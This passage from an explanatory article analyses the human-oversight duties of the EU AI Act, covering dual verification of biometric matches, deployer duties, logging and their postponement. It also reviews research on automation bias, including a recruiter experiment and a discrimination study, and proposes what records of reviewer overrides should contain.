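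The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If they consider two checks disproportionate, EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

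If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if both see the same blurred image and the same confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check will catch fewer errors. The rule also leads to more true matches being rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, the pair will reject 19%.

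### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so buying a system with a stop button is not enough. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when certain kinds of high-risk system, including those used in hiring, make or assist decisions about them.

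The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, and neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer. An employer could appoint a well-trained recruiter but give them far too many applications to read. A regulator might object that the recruiter lacks the necessary support, but would have to argue this case by case.

The European Commission's *Article 12* also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, to help identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws say otherwise. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. For other high-risk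 systems, Article 12 does not expressly require logs to identify the reviewer or record whether the reviewer overrode the system.

### Postponement and guidance

These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The law took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics must now comply from December 2, 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from August 2, 2028.

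Technical standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into requirements a company can test. A draft standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final. The German standards body DIN lists a separate draft on human oversight, dated September 2026. The Commission has issued draft guidelines, but they concern transparency and which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

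In the meantime, companies can consult a non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. The agency recommends that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate each action, even when there are many, but acknowledges that large volumes often make this impossible. Users of coding agents approve nearly every request, which suggests that such validation can become a formality.

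A more promising idea in the guide is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. For example, it might propose an unsuitable insulin dose, which the doctor should reject and correct. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could cause harm. A reviewer who fails the test probably needs help. But a reviewer who passes may still miss errors at work, because people may concentrate harder during a test than they do months later, when real errors are rare.

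### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules of this kind can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require, yet the policies legitimize flawed algorithms because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person may also take the blame for failures that the agency or the software company could have prevented.

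Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A practitioner interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also warned that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. But experiments on reviewers can test only whether people are able to oversee a system. To show that the rules legitimize bad systems, researchers would need evidence that agencies adopted algorithms they would otherwise have rejected.

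Supporters of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, also lists protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable. A rejected applicant can explain an unusual circumstance to a person, who may recognise that it matters even if the software has no field for it. Many people also consider it degrading to have a machine decide something important about them without anyone listening. If the decision was wrong, an identifiable person has to answer for it.

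These are good reasons to involve a person, but they do not justify every arrangement Article 14 allows. Someone who approves a rejection after a few seconds has not listened to the applicant and may be unable to explain the decision. The dignity and contestability arguments give stronger support to a careful second look when an applicant objects than to a quick approval of every case. The accountability argument holds only if the person had a real chance to decide differently.

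### An experiment with 181 recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of an AI tool affects the people who check it. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and up to $20 extra for accuracy.

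He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect tool, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the main task of 32 applications. The table gives approximate results, adjusted for differences between recruiters and excluding 19 who failed an attention check.

| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
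|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% tool, which is the experiment's clearest evidence that a better tool can reduce effort. But recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool, and the two tool groups did not differ measurably in how often they clicked to see more of an application. The difference in time seems to have arisen because the weaker tool made recruiters more careful than usual, not because the better tool made them careless.

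Dell'Acqua concludes that the better tool also led to less accurate decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. On a 10-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

His explanation is that people check only when checking seems worth the trouble. In his model, a correct decision is worth 1, checking costs C and always reveals the right answer. A recruiter therefore checks only if

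C ≤ probability that the candidate is good ≤ 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If a tool leaves the recruiter 85% sure about a candidate, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by 15 percentage points, which is more than C, so checking is worthwhile. If a better tool leaves the recruiter 92% sure, checking adds only 8 points, so the recruiter accepts the recommendation without checking, and the 8% of recommendations that are wrong get through.

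The model depends on perfect checking, but the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without a tool. With the tool that was 85% accurate, they were right 74% of the time. Following its every recommendation would have made them right about 85% of the time, so in this task their overrides lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Even recruiters who knew that their tool was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

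Training and experience may not solve this problem. The perfect tool raised accuracy by about 17 points among recruiters with little experience, but by only about 11 among those with more. Experienced recruiters did better with the weaker tool, which made more errors for them to correct. Article 26 requires competent overseers, but someone who is competent at the underlying job may still not be good at judging when to override the system.

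These results support Green's doubts about people's abilities. The experiment did not test the defence based on dignity and accountability, because it had no applicants who could object and nobody had to explain a decision. It also covered one narrow task in which the recruiters were told to ignore everything except mathematical ability, so they had little use for private information.

### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

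*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Joint Research Centre, 2025), a study by the European Commission's research centre, examined whether human oversight prevents discrimination, one of the Act's fundamental rights concerns. In an experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study identified a need for guidance on when to override the AI's advice.

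This is stronger evidence against relying on Article 14 alone, because the participants were professionals and the harm was one that overseers are supposed to prevent. Discrimination is also hard for a reviewer to notice in a single rejection, although the pattern is obvious across a thousand, so an audit of the system's recommendations could find it more easily.

But oversight sometimes works. The Allegheny hotline staff, who had other information, caught many wrong scores. Because results vary so much between settings, Green's demand for evidence is more convincing than a general rule that either requires or rejects human review. An agency could compare the tool alone, staff alone and the two together on past cases with known outcomes, then repeat the test after staff have used the system for several months. This would take time and money, and some decisions have no outcome that anyone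 can check.

The Act comes closest to Green's proposal in Article 27, which requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission has asked for comments on a questionnaire for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Under Article 27, deployers must describe the planned human oversight but do not have to prove that it works.

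### What a record of overrides must contain

When a decision causes harm, a court or regulator needs to know more than who made it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happened. It argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. AESIA recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action. Its companion guide on records (AESIA, 2025) suggests fields such as the software version, the input data, the user and the justification for a decision.

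A useful record would combine these with details of the conditions in which the reviewer worked.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, input data and proposed action | Whether the fault lay in the provider's system or the deployer's data |
| The evidence and warnings on the reviewer's screen | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the problem |
| The reviewer's name, training and authority to refuse | Whether the deployer appointed a suitable person |
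| When the case was opened and decided, and how many cases the reviewer had that day | Whether there was time to review it |
| The executed action and the reviewer's reason | What the reviewer decided and why |
| Any escalation, and the reply | Whether managers ignored a concern |

In a hypothetical case, software misreads a qualification on a job application and recommends rejection, and the reviewer agrees after four seconds. The employer expects each reviewer to handle 900 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every 32 seconds. If the log contained only the rejection and the reviewer's name, the reviewer could easily become a moral crumple zone. With a fuller record, a court could also consider the provider's faulty software and the employer's quota. The same kind of record would count against a reviewer who usually had two minutes per application and spent most of the day watching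 videos.

The log has to cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because failing to intervene can also cause harm. It should separate what the reviewer knew at the time from what investigators discovered later. Otherwise, a reasonable override that turned out badly may look negligent.

Even a detailed record cannot prove that the reviewer was paying attention. The deployer often holds the records that could show its own fault, so a court needs some assurance that nobody has altered them.

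The six-month minimum may be too short for this purpose. The prosecutors in Tempe charged the test driver more than two years after the crash, and the Florida jury reached its verdict against Tesla about six years after the collision. A person who loses a job opportunity may not suspect an error until months later. Deployers would need to keep the relevant records for as long as someone can still bring a claim, while deleting personal data they no longer need.
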